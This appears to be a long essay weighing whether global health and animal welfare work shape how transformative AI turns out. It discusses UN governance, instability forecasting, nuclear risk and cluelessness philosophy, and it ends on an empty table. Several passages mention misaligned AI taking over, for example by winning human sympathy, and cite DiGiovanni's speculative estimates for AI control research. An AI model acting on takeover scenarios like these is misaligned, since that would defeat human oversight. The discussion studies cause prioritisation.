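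Poorer countries have more of a voice at the United Nations. In February 2026 the General Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint 40 experts to a panel that will review research on AI every year (United Nations, *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, 2026). China voted in favour, and only the United States and Paraguay voted against. The American delegate said that "AI governance is not a matter for the U.N. to dictate" (AP, 2026). Support was much narrower in November, when a UN committee approved a draft resolution on the UN's role in discussing non-military AI by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions (EconoTimes, *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote*, 2026). Both the United States and the European Union had objected.

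Even if these bodies had more power, poorer governments might not use it to ask for caution. The UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva in July, drew more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an analysis on an international law blog, found very little in their statements about a forum that could stop AI from becoming a risk to peace or security. The theme most likely to produce commitments was access to the technology. In consultations before the meeting, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first, according to IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026). A government with more room to negotiate might therefore use it to ask for chips and training.

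Poorer countries could also matter as AI partners. Asia Times (2026) reported that China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries in July, mainly in the Global South. If the United States and China compete for such partners, a group of these countries could perhaps insist on safety conditions, but the competition might just as easily deepen the rivalry.

This affects Hinchcliffe's comparison. If American and Chinese decisions matter most, slight pressure on the US government from higher food prices could matter more than a lot of relief for Malawi's government. But a hen campaign in Poland would put no pressure on the US government.

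### Health and unstable governments

The best evidence that better health eases the strain on governments comes from attempts to forecast political crises. In *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability* (2010), Goldstone, Bates and colleagues looked for conditions that distinguish countries on the verge of instability from those that stay stable. They counted civil wars, genocides, collapses of central government and sharp moves away from democracy as instability. They found 141 episodes between 1955 and 2003, which began in only 1.9% of the country-years they examined.

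Because such events are rare, they borrowed the case-control method, which medical researchers use to study uncommon diseases:

1. They took the 117 outbreaks for which they had reliable data from two years earlier.
2. They matched each outbreak with three randomly chosen countries from the same region that were stable at the time, which gave 351 controls.
3. They compared conditions in both groups two years before the outbreak.

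Four facts about a country were enough to classify about 80% of both groups correctly: its type of government, its infant mortality, whether at least four of its neighbours had armed conflicts, and whether the state discriminated against a minority. The odds of instability were 6.6 times as high for countries at the 75th percentile of infant mortality as for those at the 25th (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.9). A later paper, *Explainable models for forecasting the emergence of political instability* (Baillie, Howe and colleagues, 2021), also used infant mortality, with type of government and years since the last crisis as its only other predictors.

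However, Goldstone and his co-authors chose their variables for how well they predict, and a good predictor need not be a cause. Infant mortality is probably high where a state is poor, corrupt or unable to run clinics, and any of these could bring a government down. A charity that hands out malaria nets reduces deaths without changing much else about the state, so it may do little to keep the government from falling.

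If the whole relationship is causal, which is a generous assumption, the study's figures imply that cutting a country's infant mortality by 1% would lower its odds of instability by about 1.6%. In a country with a million births and 60,000 infant deaths a year, a 1% cut saves 600 infants a year. The table shows how many infants such a programme would save, on average, for each outbreak of instability it prevented, and how much preventing that outbreak would have to improve the odds of a good AI transition to be worth as much as the infants' lives.

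| Yearly risk of instability | Infants saved per outbreak prevented | Break-even change in the odds if S = 8 billion | Break-even change in the odds if S = 100 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9% (average) | 2 million | 1 in 4,000 | 1 in 50 million |
| 10% (fragile state) | 420,000 | 1 in 19,000 | 1 in 240 million |

If only people alive today count, it is hard to believe that preventing one civil war in a poor country would improve the odds that transformative AI turns out well by the 1 in 4,000 needed to break even. With 100 trillion lives at stake, the break-even change is 1 in 50 million, which is harder to rule out because a civil war might draw in the great powers or spoil a summit. But this is the most favourable case, and if only a tenth of the relationship is causal, each break-even change is ten times larger.

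This route may work fairly quickly. Goldstone and his co-authors measured infant mortality two years before the outbreak of instability, so if infant mortality does affect stability, it may do so long before the surviving children start work. A programme that began in 2026 might help by 2030.

Health *aid* adds further complications, because when a donor pays for bed nets, the government can spend what it saves on teachers or on its army. Donors also tend to avoid places that are too dangerous to work in, so countries that receive aid could look more stable even if aid did nothing. A fair test would need places that received aid for reasons unrelated to their politics, as in the Kenyan deworming trial. Hinchcliffe offered no such evidence. It is also unclear how any goodwill from aid would affect AI diplomacy. A health programme might make Malawi friendlier to the United States, but an agreement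 on AI needs China and the United States to trust each other, and people may not credit any government for nets from a private charity.

Work on democracy looks more promising, since type of government was the study's strongest predictor of instability. But helping an autocracy only halfway towards democracy could make it less stable. The odds of instability were about 37 times as high in partial democracies with bitterly divided factions as in full autocracies, while full democracies did not differ reliably from autocracies. In the countries that build AI, democracy also matters because courts and elections might stop a leader from using AI to take lasting power. A project that protected those checks in the United States would affect the AI transition much more directly than one that stabilized a distant government.

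### What carries over from climate and pandemics

The Rethink Priorities team suggested that investing in biosecurity (protection against dangerous germs) also builds expertise and institutions that could be invaluable in an AI crisis. They mentioned frameworks for international cooperation and systems for detecting pathogens. More speculatively, they thought that progress on climate change might make countries more prosperous and cooperative.

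Some institutional designs seem to carry over to AI. The UN's new AI panel will summarise existing research for governments, much as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does. The US-China alert system resembles the systems countries use to warn one another of disease outbreaks. But anyone can copy a design once it exists, and another grant for climate work doesn't make the climate panel any easier to copy, so the case for new spending has to rest on other benefits.

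Disaster prevention is more likely to help with AI through the people it trains than through the facilities it builds. Officials who have managed an emergency across borders could apply that experience to AI within months, whereas a laboratory that sequences viruses cannot detect a dangerous AI training run. A donor who takes this indirect effect seriously would therefore favour projects that train such officials over, for example, a vaccine trial that does equal direct good.

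The hope that trust will spread from one subject to another is harder to assess, but it has some support. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported that American and Chinese officials discussed AI in September during trade talks. George Chen, a consultant quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, thought the two countries might start with farm trade because it is relatively easy, and that early results could build trust. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests that China saw earlier AI talks rather like past climate dialogues, as a way to steady the whole relationship. The Americans treated the AI talks more as a matter of national security.

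But cooperation in one area often does not spread to others. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times reports in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) that in Shenzhen Xi praised joint work against drugs and online fraud. That work had not prevented the new chip restrictions. Cooperation does not always spread even within one subject. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that the United States will discuss AI with China but rejects a role for the UN, and that Trump used the same trip to oppose global AI rules. If talks on AI depend on the wider relationship, a quarrel over Taiwan could also end them, even if the two countries work together well on climate.

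This greatly weakens Hinchcliffe's suggestion that animal welfare helps by bringing climate targets closer. Persuading people to eat less beef reduces emissions, but moving hens out of cages may not. To affect how AI turns out, any reduction would also have to improve relations between governments, and that improvement would have to extend to AI.

### Nuclear war and rivalry

Nuclear weapons are much more directly connected to AI, because the United States and China are both nuclear powers. A war between them could destroy data centres and kill many of the people who build AI. If humanity survived, the work might pass to other countries or to military programmes with no outside oversight. A government that expected another attack would be reluctant to spend a year on safety tests.

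Severe rivalry could do some of the same damage without a war. Each side would have more reason to hurry and to keep its accidents secret, and might mistake a warning sent through the alert system for a trick. Trump's reluctance to add guardrails shows how concern about a competitor can discourage caution even when relations are fairly good.

A rough calculation illustrates how much of the value of nuclear work might come from its effect on the AI transition. Toby Ord once estimated the risk of existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at 1 in 1,000 from nuclear weapons and 1 in 10 from AI, figures he has since revised slightly. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a major nuclear war has a 2% chance of happening before the AI transition and would lower the chance of a good transition by ten percentage points. Removing the risk of war would then raise the chance of a good transition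 by 0.2 percentage points, or 1 in 500, twice Ord's estimate of the direct nuclear risk. If a war lowered the chance by only one point, the improvement would be 1 in 5,000, a fifth of his estimate.

A war might also raise the odds that transformative AI goes well. Rebuilding chip factories could take many years, and the delay might help if safety research survived and needed time more than computers. Yudkowsky's argument about slower growth would support this. But a devastated world would probably also lose researchers, institutions and trust, so it seems unlikely that most wars would leave people better prepared.

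The effect of smaller crises on AI is less clear. The COVID-19 pandemic did not obviously slow AI, since OpenAI published GPT-3, the forerunner of the model behind ChatGPT, in the pandemic's first months. But a frightening event can lead governments to act. In 2026 the Trump administration pressed Anthropic to disable two of its models worldwide after a hacking incident linked to China, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*. This is only one case, and the incident involved AI, which made the models an obvious target for restrictions. A famine or a flood would give politicians no specific reason to regulate AI, and might leave them too busy to do so. The possibility that crises lead to regulation is therefore a stronger objection to preventing small AI accidents than to preventing wars and epidemics.

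### When AI makes other disasters likelier

AI also affects the value of work in other cause areas. Clatterbuck's example of restricting the ingredients for biological weapons shows how large this effect could be. Suppose 100 people want to make such a weapon, one of them knows how, and the restriction stops half of those who know how. On average, it prevents half an attempt. If AI raises the number who know how to 20, the same restriction prevents ten attempts, so it is worth 20 times as much. The gain would be smaller if AI also helped people find substitutes for the restricted ingredients.

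Nuclear work could become more valuable for similar reasons. AI that could find hidden submarines might make a country fear losing its ability to strike back, which would tempt it to fire early in a crisis. A country might also attack because it expected a rival to gain permanent dominance through AI. The presidents' agreement on military decisions deals with a different danger, that of a machine starting a war by itself. Unlike a limit on missiles, it will also be hard to verify, because inspectors cannot easily tell how much of a decision a computer made.

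Biosecurity and nuclear work can be valuable in this way without improving AI. AI raises the direct benefit of the work, while Hinchcliffe's argument concerns how the work changes the odds that the transition goes well. The same good is easy to count twice. Someone who regards an AI-assisted pandemic as one way for the transition to go badly can count its prevention as a direct benefit or as an improvement in the odds, but not both.

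A reader of the Rethink Priorities post proposed cutting funding for slow projects on poverty, animals and climate, raising it for AI, and holding it steady for nuclear and pandemic work. The reader believed that funders were instead keeping up their spending on poverty and animals, and that money for existential risks other than AI had fallen dramatically. The Rethink Priorities team deferred to the reader on the facts and thought the proposal could be sensible. They added that if a funder puts AI and other existential risks in one category with a fixed budget, every extra dollar for AI must come from work on the other risks.

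## When the direction and size of the effect are unknown

Most of the effects that other causes might have on AI could be good or bad. Economic growth might make people more careful with AI, or lead them to build it faster. A campaign for hens might lead companies to build more compassionate systems, or provoke farmers into winning permanent protection for their farms. If health aid makes a government more stable, that government might ask for safety rules or for more chips. So nobody can say with much confidence whether Δp, the change in the odds of a good transition in the formula for a project's value, is positive.

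Cause A in the earlier example saves 200 lives directly and improves the odds by 1 in a billion. Now keep the size of that effect but make its direction uncertain, with a 55% chance that it helps and a 45% chance that it does equal harm. The expected change in the odds is

0.55 × (1 in a billion) − 0.45 × (1 in a billion) = 1 in 10 billion

With 100 trillion lives at stake, that is worth 10,000 lives, fifty times the direct benefit. The table shows how A's total value changes with the 55% figure.

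| Chance that A's effect on AI is good | Total if S = 100 trillion | Total if S = 8 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 10,200 | 200.8 |
| 50.1% | 400 | 200 |
| 50% | 200 | 200 |
| 49.9% | 0 | 200 |
| 45% | −9,800 | 199.2 |

If the stakes are large, almost all of project A's value depends on whether we guess that its chance of improving how transformative AI turns out is 55% or 50%, and below 49.9% the project is worse than doing nothing. Nobody can estimate such a chance to the nearest tenth of a percentage point. If only people alive today count, the guess hardly matters.

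The ranking of the causes is just as sensitive to the chance that the effect is good. Cause B saves 50 lives directly and has three times as large an effect on AI as cause A. If the same open question, such as whether growth makes the transition safer, decides the direction of both effects, B ranks above A only if the chance of a good effect is above about 50.04%.

### Unknowns that cancel and unknowns that don't

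Philosophers call it cluelessness when we have no good grounds to judge whether an action's long-run effects are good or bad overall. Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), distinguishes simple from complex cases. In her example of a simple case, someone stops on the way home to help an old lady across the road. This delays other people by a few seconds, and some of them will conceive a child that day. Because of the delay, they will almost certainly conceive a different child, who will do different things and have different descendants.

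The number of people affected grows with each generation, so these effects don't fade. They don't actually cancel out either. If 10,000 later effects each add or subtract one life at random, the total will typically be about 80 lives away from zero, and with a million effects, about 800. So the helper will never know whether stopping turned out for the best.

The helper can still judge which choice is better in expectation. Stopping to help the old lady might lead to the birth of a tyrant, but so might walking on, and there is no reason to think either choice makes that more likely. These possibilities cancel out in the calculation, so stopping is better because it gets her across safely.

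This reasoning relies on the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities to possibilities when no evidence favours any of them. The philosopher James Lenman objected that the principle is false. One well-known difficulty is that the probabilities depend on how one divides up the possibilities. For example, the chance that an unseen book is red is a half if the options are "red" and "not red", but a tenth if the options are red and nine other colours. Greaves thinks the principle causes far less trouble than Lenman supposed. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019), a reply to Greaves, argues that her distinction fails and that the problem is worse than she believes.

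In complex cases there are reasons on both sides, and nobody knows how to weigh them. In *Maximal cluelessness*, Mogensen (2019) discusses Greaves's example of malaria nets. Saving children may increase the future population, or reduce it if parents respond by having fewer children, and there is some evidence for each. It is even harder to say whether a larger population would be good. Paying for nets with private donations, rather than through local health services, may also have political consequences that are hard to measure.

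A donor can't assume that these effects cancel out, as the helper could, because there are specific reasons to expect each of them from nets. The same is true of most effects on AI. Yudkowsky and Karnofsky both gave reasons for their opposite views of growth, so a donor who settles on 50% because the question is open is guessing as much as one who settles on 55%.

### A range instead of a number

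If the evidence doesn't support any exact probability, one response is to use a range. Mogensen represents a person's beliefs by a set of probability functions, each of which assigns exact probabilities. Under the maximality rule, a person should prefer one option to another only if it has a higher expected value under every function in the set.

Suppose the committee members' estimates of the chance that A's effect is good range from 45% to 55%. With 100 trillion lives at stake, A's total value ranges from −9,800 to 10,200 lives, while doing nothing is worth zero. The members disagree about which is better, so the donor has no reason to prefer either one. This differs from a tie, which any small improvement to A would break. If A saved 300 lives directly instead of 200, the range would be −9,700 to 10,300 and the members would still disagree.

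Whether the members agree depends on the stakes. With 8 billion lives at stake, every member puts A's value between 199.2 and 200.8, and they all agree that the project is worth funding. They still agree as long as fewer than 2 trillion lives are at stake. On Thorstad's correction, the stakes are below that if the risk of extinction stays above about half a percent per century. People who accept his arithmetic therefore have much less reason to worry about cluelessness, but they also have less reason to rank causes by their effects on AI.

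Mogensen compares the Against Malaria Foundation, which could save a young child's life for about $4,500, with Make-A-Wish, which spends about $7,500 to grant a wish to a seriously ill child. Mogensen argues that someone who cares only about doing the most good, and who follows the maximality rule, need not prefer either charity to the other.

He presents this as a challenge that someone may yet meet. He also admits that the maximality rule has faults. If half the committee ranks three projects X, Y, Z and the other half ranks them Z, Y, X, the rule can permit Y, which no member thinks best. But he finds that the alternatives have problems too, and concludes that no compelling theory takes the long run seriously, accounts for how uncertain it is and still supports the usual rankings.

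### Possibilities nobody has thought of

People who use a range of probabilities still assume that they know what the possibilities are. DiGiovanni (2025), in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, argues that they don't. Someone who campaigns for the welfare of digital minds might learn, for example, that the campaign could help a misaligned AI to win human sympathy and take over. DiGiovanni thinks it is very unclear how much this discovery should lead the campaigner to expect that undiscovered possibilities are bad too. People also discover possibilities in a biased way. Those who are keen to act tend to think of reasons for acting, and what occurs to anyone depends on what they happen to read and whom they talk to.

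The possibilities people do know about are also vague. "Misaligned AI takes over" could mean that AI fills the reachable universe with paperclips or leaves humanity 1% of it. DiGiovanni would calculate each project's value under every reasonable way of filling in such details, and call one project better than another only if its value is higher under all of them. He knows of no project that passes this test, so he thinks concern for the total good gives nobody a reason to choose one cause over another. In a later post, also called *Cluelessness*, DiGiovanni (2026) adds that things can still matter, because people can act on honesty, compassion and other values that don't depend on adding up all the consequences.

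One can doubt Hinchcliffe's ranking without going nearly that far, because nobody can tell the direction of the very slight effects that malaria nets and hen campaigns have on AI. *The Train to Arbitraryland*, an entry in a 2026 competition for criticisms of DiGiovanni's argument, objects that it is unclear where to draw the line between problems people understand well enough to trust a best guess and problems they don't. Wherever one draws it, the effect of a malaria net on superintelligence is probably among the problems they don't understand well enough.

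### Acting on a best guess

Many people reply that a donor has to do *something* with the money and should therefore use the best estimate available. *Solving the moral cluelessness problem with Bayesian joint probability distributions* sets out the traditional version of this view, in which each person settles on their own probabilities and the best option is the one with the highest expected value under them. Two people with the same evidence may therefore reach different answers. For bed nets, the post suggests estimating each link in the causal chain separately, such as whether a change in birth rates today affects them in the long run.

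A commenter on *Andreas Mogensen's "Maximal Cluelessness"*, a 2019 forum discussion, thought that similar arguments would also stop people from looking after themselves, and said he would still look before stepping into the road. The cases differ because people have plenty of experience with traffic, while nobody has seen how an AI transition turns out. DiGiovanni also answers that having to choose doesn't give someone a reason to prefer one option. For example, someone who enters 55% because a spreadsheet needs a number hasn't learned anything about whether bed nets help.

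In *Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness*, Richard Chappell (2026) accepts that such questions are often extremely difficult, but denies that this rules out a reasonable view. The evidence might support an exact probability even if nobody can say how to find it. He thinks people can reasonably expect a nuclear war to be bad for the world overall, and that an argument to the contrary must contain a mistake.

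A commenter asked why anyone should trust Richard Chappell over an imagined "Anti-Richard", who judges that nuclear war would be good because the survivors might be more peaceful or because aliens with better values might replace humanity. Chappell replied that one can ask this about any philosophical judgment, and that people have to look at the claims and decide which are more credible. The commenter wasn't satisfied, arguing that there is reason to trust common opinion about cliffs because people who misjudge them die, but that nothing similar has corrected anyone's opinions about the long-term future. This is a fair worry about slight effects, but it hardly makes nuclear war as likely to be good as bad.

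Chappell also proposes a rule of thumb that actions which do visible good are more likely to do good than harm in the long run. If he is right, both nets and hen campaigns probably help with AI. But the rule gives no reason to expect the cause with the smaller direct benefit to have the larger effect on AI, so it supports both causes without justifying a new ranking.

He also suggests that effects nobody can judge give no reason for or against anything, so the choice depends on the visible benefits. DiGiovanni thinks that people who set such effects aside should arguably favour causes with near-term benefits. A donor choosing between nets and hens would then return to the ordinary comparison that Hinchcliffe wanted to replace.

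A compromise is to give speculative effects less than full weight. At a weight of one thousandth, A's 10,000 expected lives add only 10 to the 200 it saves directly, but at one tenth they add 1,000 and still outweigh the direct effect. It is hard to see what evidence would favour one weight over the other. The 55% was also already meant to reflect this doubt.

*Whose expected value?* proposes that a best guess is a guess about what a far more powerful reasoner would expect, given the same evidence. This explains how some guesses can be better than others. However, according to the post, people who seriously asked themselves what such a reasoner would think might end up much less certain about what their projects achieve.

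### Whether investigation would help

Lewis (2023), in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, treats the problem as one of fragile probabilities, which new evidence could easily move. If A's 55% is fragile, finding out more could be extremely valuable. Suppose research had equal chances of moving it to 95% or 15%. The donor would fund A in the first case, when it is worth 90,200 lives, and keep the money in the second. On average that is worth 45,100 lives, compared with 10,200 for funding A without the research. But if research would only move the 55% to 54% or 56%, it would make no difference, because the donor would fund A either way.

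Karnofsky expected something like the second case. In their recorded call of August 2013, he and colleagues discussed whether GiveWell should study long-run effects more. One participant suggested that GiveWell stop refining its estimates of how many deaths bed nets prevent and instead ask how lower infant mortality changes a country over 50, 100 or 1,000 years. Karnofsky agreed that such questions were very important but objected that an hour spent on them taught him little. GiveWell had already read the research on how child mortality affects birth rates and economic growth, and found that many people had worked on these questions for a long time with little progress.

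He said that analysis of this kind had almost never changed GiveWell's priorities. The main exception was the finding that money goes much further in poor countries than in rich ones, and he had come to trust that only after seeing the poverty figures, travelling and talking to many people. By contrast, he could find out with a couple of phone calls whether other funders were already crowding a field. He wanted to learn about the causes first and leave the long-run questions until last, because he didn't expect the answers to those questions to be solid enough to rule anything out.

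Animal welfare came up as a test case. Another participant described a common argument in Oxford that reducing poverty has large later effects because it empowers people, whereas helping farm animals doesn't empower anyone who will shape the next century. Karnofsky leaned the same way but refused to drop factory farming on those grounds. He thought work done exceptionally well often has good effects that nobody could have predicted. Eleven years later, Hinchcliffe's slight preference for global health resembled the Oxford argument and had no better evidence behind it.

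Wiblin answered that hardly anyone had tried. That might mean the task is impossible, or that early work would make rapid progress, as it had in other fields. He proposed having half a dozen people work on it publicly for a couple of years, so that others could learn from any failure. He thought the experiment was more likely than not to produce few concrete recommendations, but that success would be very valuable. Another participant argued that GiveWell should study what donors can change alongside what is worth changing, since each affects where to look for the other. Karnofsky said he would be glad to see somebody do the research, but still thought GiveWell had better uses for its time.

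Later work on growth partly supports both of them. Economists have learned which assumptions make growth safe or dangerous, which is progress, but they haven't established which assumptions fit AI.

### Proxies

If nobody can measure an effect on the AI transition directly, perhaps they can measure a proxy for it. In the 2013 call, Shulman said there were at least a dozen plausible candidates, including total economic output, income per person, the logarithm of income (which tracks happiness better than income does), population, years of healthy life and the distribution of economic power between countries.

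The choice of proxy can change the ranking. Spending on drug research or better computer chips tends to rise with total output, whereas peace and good institutions tend to be found where income per person is higher. Shulman mentioned India and Pakistan, which are large enough to afford nuclear weapons but were still fairly poor and unstable. Someone who worries about such countries might prefer projects that raise incomes, such as deworming or vitamins, to projects that mainly save lives. Malaria nets do some of both. He also warned that a project that greatly improves one measure often makes another worse.

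*What proxies to use for flow-through effects?*, which he posted that December, adds that raising a proxy from outside may break its link with the things people care about. Richer countries fight fewer wars, for instance, but if good government causes both the wealth and the peace, sending money will not bring peace. Total output is easy to measure, but like any proxy for how well the world is doing, it leaves donors with the hardest question, which is whether more of it would make the AI transition safer.

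### Options that look good in many scenarios

In *Charity Cost-Effectiveness in an Uncertain World* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2013), Brian Tomasik explains why he stopped assuming that unknown effects cancel out. In an imagined argument with his younger self, he considers safer seat belts. They save lives, but the people they save go on to eat thousands of chickens and fish. Safer cars also encourage driving and therefore car parks, which has the benefit of leaving less room for wild animals to live short and painful lives. But more driving worsens climate change, which could make countries less willing to compromise. Each added effect reverses the verdict, so a donor's conclusion depends on where they stop counting.

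Tomasik favors work that seems good across a wide range of scenarios, such as promoting cooperation, democracy and careful thought about ethics. He imagines an altruist in 1800 who knew almost nothing of modern economics, physics or biology. The altruist would almost certainly not have picked the issue that mattered most centuries later, but might have guessed that peace and wisdom would be useful. Tomasik leaves economic growth and technology off his list because altruists disagree about whether they are good.

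On this test, a health programme that affects AI mainly through growth does badly. One that makes governments more cooperative does better, and so might animal work that gets people to think harder about ethics. Tomasik also suspects that, because of side effects, charities differ much less in value than they seem to. In 2008 he asked researchers at the Singularity Institute, an early AI safety group, about their work and heard of nothing that seemed even ten times as valuable as what good academics were doing. He later decided that the academics' work had mattered more than he realised. If he is right, the hundredfold gap between cause A and the direct AI project in the invented example is probably too wide.

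Even the items on his list can backfire. Democracy is one example, because Goldstone and his colleagues found that partial democracies with bitter factions were the least stable governments in their study. DiGiovanni objects more generally that a project that looks good in every scenario people have imagined may do badly in the scenarios they haven't.

He also shows that, under the maximality rule, being sure to do some good doesn't make a project the better choice. A project worth between 10 and 20 lives on every estimate is clearly better than nothing, whereas A, at −9,800 to 10,200, is not. Yet some members of the committee think A is far better than the safe project and others think it is far worse, so neither counts as better under the rule. Tomasik's advice therefore needs another reason for avoiding options that might do great harm. Tomasik thinks most specific projects are about as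 likely to do harm as good, so broad ones are the best hope of achieving anything in expectation. He denies that his advice rests on dislike of risk.

### Whether the objection also applies to direct work on AI

Greaves and MacAskill are fairly confident that people who work on AI safety know whether their work helps or harms. In a passage that DiGiovanni quotes, they say that no reasonable set of probabilities would include one on which reducing AI risk saves only 0.001 lives per $100. DiGiovanni thinks they underestimate how easily the work could backfire.

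DiGiovanni's example is AI control, which aims to stop AI systems from doing serious harm even if they are misaligned. Research on control might speed up the development of more capable AI, or make companies that adopt its methods worry less about misalignment. It might also attract people who would otherwise have done something more useful, or intensify a race between countries that ends in a war with new weapons. DiGiovanni guesses that a control project might change the chance of a lasting AI takeover by anything from −2 to +1 percentage points. He says he pulled his numbers "out of thin air", and argues that nobody can justify narrower ranges.

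He then calculates the project's value, on an arbitrary scale, in three pairs of cases. In each pair, a change in the assumptions turns the project from good to bad.

| Change in the assumptions | Value before | Value after |
|---|---|---|
| A future under benevolent humans is worth 0.2 instead of 2.0, when one under misaligned AI is worth 0.7 | +0.0058 | −0.0122 |
| The project raises the chance of takeover by half a percentage point instead of lowering it by as much | +0.0005 | −0.0045 |
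| Four-fifths of the added chance of a benevolent human future goes instead to unforeseen futures that are worse than nothing | +0.0010 | −0.0003 |

The first reversal holds only if a future under misaligned AI would be better than one under benevolent humans. Many people will find that hard to accept, and anyone who accepts it has a different view of which transition is good. The other two reversals are harder to dismiss because safety researchers themselves worry about speeding up AI and giving companies false confidence.

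This does more damage when the range of probabilities includes 50%. The direct AI project in the invented example changes the odds by 100 in a billion, with 100 trillion lives at stake. If the chance that it helps is between 45% and 55%, its value is between minus 1 million and plus 1 million lives, and the committee is split again. If the chance is between 60% and 80%, the value is between 2 million and 6 million lives, and every member is in favour.

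There are reasons to put direct work in the higher range. People choose these projects for their effect on AI, can test whether a method catches misbehaviour, and can stop if it doesn't. They can't test its effect on a race between companies or countries, so some projects may still do harm on balance. Tomasik similarly wrote in 2013 that not all work on AI is necessarily good and that ethical and social questions should advance faster than purely technical ones. A donor can act on that by favouring safety projects that do little to make AI more capable, whereas a donor funding malaria nets has no obvious way to select for better effects on AI.

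## Whether direct work on AI always comes first

If donors rank causes by their effects on AI, work aimed at AI seems bound to rank first. A researcher who looks for ways to catch a model deceiving its users chose the project for its effect on AI, whereas a charity that hands out malaria nets is trying to reduce malaria, and any help with AI is a by-product. It would be strange if such by-products regularly did more to improve how AI turns out than work chosen for that purpose.

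The forum post *Longtermists should work on AI* argues that people who already put the long-run future first can hardly be neutral about AI, because it will probably turn out either extremely good or extremely bad. Besides preventing a disaster, they could gain a benevolent superintelligence that would speed up the growth of knowledge, wealth or whatever else they value. In a similar discussion, a commenter who expects AI to matter most for the long run suggested that 5% of longtermists would be enough to explore the other topics. On this view, Hinchcliffe compared two indirect ways of influencing AI when people could work on it directly.

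### Suspicious convergence

In *Beware surprising and suspicious convergence*, Gregory Lewis (2016) imagines a conversation in which Oliver argues that donating to the opera is the best way to promote the arts. Eleanor tells him that she mainly cares about human welfare. Oliver answers that donating to the opera is best for human welfare too, and Eleanor may reasonably suspect that he just likes opera.

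Lewis accepts that good causes generally help one another, which he calls weak convergence. Work that benefits poor people is usually good for the far future as well, just as fast runners tend to throw far. But the fastest runner is seldom the best thrower. Elite athletes train for one event at the expense of the other, and among the many people who run almost as fast as the champion, somebody probably throws farther. If there are 100 projects, and the best one for malaria is ten times as likely as any of the others to be the best for AI, its chance of being best for AI is still only 10 in 109, or about 9%.

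A forum commenter gave an example from climate policy. Replacing coal with gas cuts air pollution about fifteenfold but emissions only twofold. The best way to clean the air may be to take sulphur out of diesel, which does little for the climate.

Lewis mainly has in mind people who become convinced that the far future matters overwhelmingly, then conclude that the charity they already supported is still the best one. They tend to say that the charity has good flow-through effects and that direct work on the future is too speculative. Lewis points out that the flow-through effects are speculative too, and that people who argue this way usually don't show that they are *less* speculative than direct work. He admits that he has made the same argument for work on global poverty.

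This is a good reason to distrust a claim that nets are the best thing to do about AI, but Hinchcliffe only asked which of two causes does more for AI. Lewis notes that coincidences are much less surprising when there are few options. If Oliver and Eleanor could only give to the opera or punch people in the face, giving to the opera would easily be better for both the arts and human welfare. Likewise, it would not be suspicious if whichever of nets and hen campaigns had the greater direct benefit also did more for AI.

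Some readers think Lewis's warning goes too far. *Convergence thesis between longtermism and neartermism*, a quickly written forum post, collects many weak arguments that it wouldn't be surprising if the best projects for the present and for the long run were the same, though it doesn't claim that they are. Another critic argues that charities with good evidence and quick results are more likely to notice if they are achieving nothing, and to close.

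Lewis allows an exception when people estimate the thing they care about so badly that a proxy may be a better guide. That could well apply to AI, where estimates of how a project changes the odds of a good outcome are so poor. But anyone relying on this exception would have to explain why deaths from malaria are a better guide than, say, a test of whether a safety method works.

The suspicion can also apply to AI work. In the LessWrong discussion of the essay, one reader was a little concerned that the site existed partly because Yudkowsky wanted to persuade people to fund safe AI research, and that so many arguments there reached that conclusion from different starting points. Lewis could think of no good examples of this among supporters of far-future causes, but said that might reflect his own bias. He suggests checking the order in which people met the arguments. The view of someone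 who moved from global health to AI is probably better evidence than the view of someone who began in AI, although friends and funders can also influence such a move.

### The outweighing debate

In July 2025, a reader told the Rethink Priorities team that AI could outweigh other causes without undercutting them. Clatterbuck's first answer did not satisfy the reader, who agreed that AI undercuts some projects but still found it very plausible that AI work *almost always* outweighs the rest. The reader also doubted that many projects gain from AI, reasoning that an idea that looked great before anyone considered AI will not generally look much better afterwards.

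Clatterbuck replied that there are probably exceptions of both kinds. Some large projects on factory farming or climate change might have huge effects in areas where AI won't help much. If some precision farming technology would let AI make factory farms more efficient, efforts to ban that technology would look much better than before. Her examples show that AI can raise a project's value, but the project might still do less good than AI work, which was the critic's point. Neither she nor the critic gave an estimate.

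A second commenter agreed that much important work lies outside technical safety and governance, but feared that people would use this to justify making only small changes to what they were already doing. People would ask whether their work was still useful instead of whether they could do much more good elsewhere. The commenter would be surprised if the most important causes were much the same for short and long timelines. Clatterbuck acknowledged the risk and said the team hadn't worked out which causes would remain important if timelines are short.

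Another reader proposed a milder claim, that AI cuts the expected value of other causes by perhaps 50–90%. Clatterbuck didn't want to replace one general rule with another, because AI can also make a problem worse or make people's current decisions matter more. A 90% cut divides a cause's value by ten. That hardly matters if 100 trillion lives are at stake, because Greaves and MacAskill's cautious estimate already puts AI work 4,000 times ahead of the nets' direct benefit. If only people alive today count, nets lead by about three to one, and a 90% cut would put AI work ahead.

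The team had its own reason to doubt that AI work comes first by default. Even if other causes achieve nothing, AI projects may achieve nothing either. If the transition is as unpredictable as people say, that weakens the case for today's AI projects too. The team also thought it unsurprising that preparing for other disasters would help with AI, since the causal links are plausible. It claimed only that such work contributes, which is the kind of modest convergence Lewis accepts.

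### How far AI work would have to fall

Funders tend to pay for the best projects first, so extra money achieves less as a field grows. A simple assumption is that each time yearly spending doubles, the next dollar achieves half as much. Greaves and MacAskill's figure of $30 million a year can serve as a rough starting point for AI. The table uses their cautious estimate of what $800,000 achieves when spent on AI, and shows how far that value must fall to match the 200 lives that the same money would directly save if spent on bed nets.

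| Lives at stake | Lives from $800,000 for AI | Fall needed | Yearly AI spending at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
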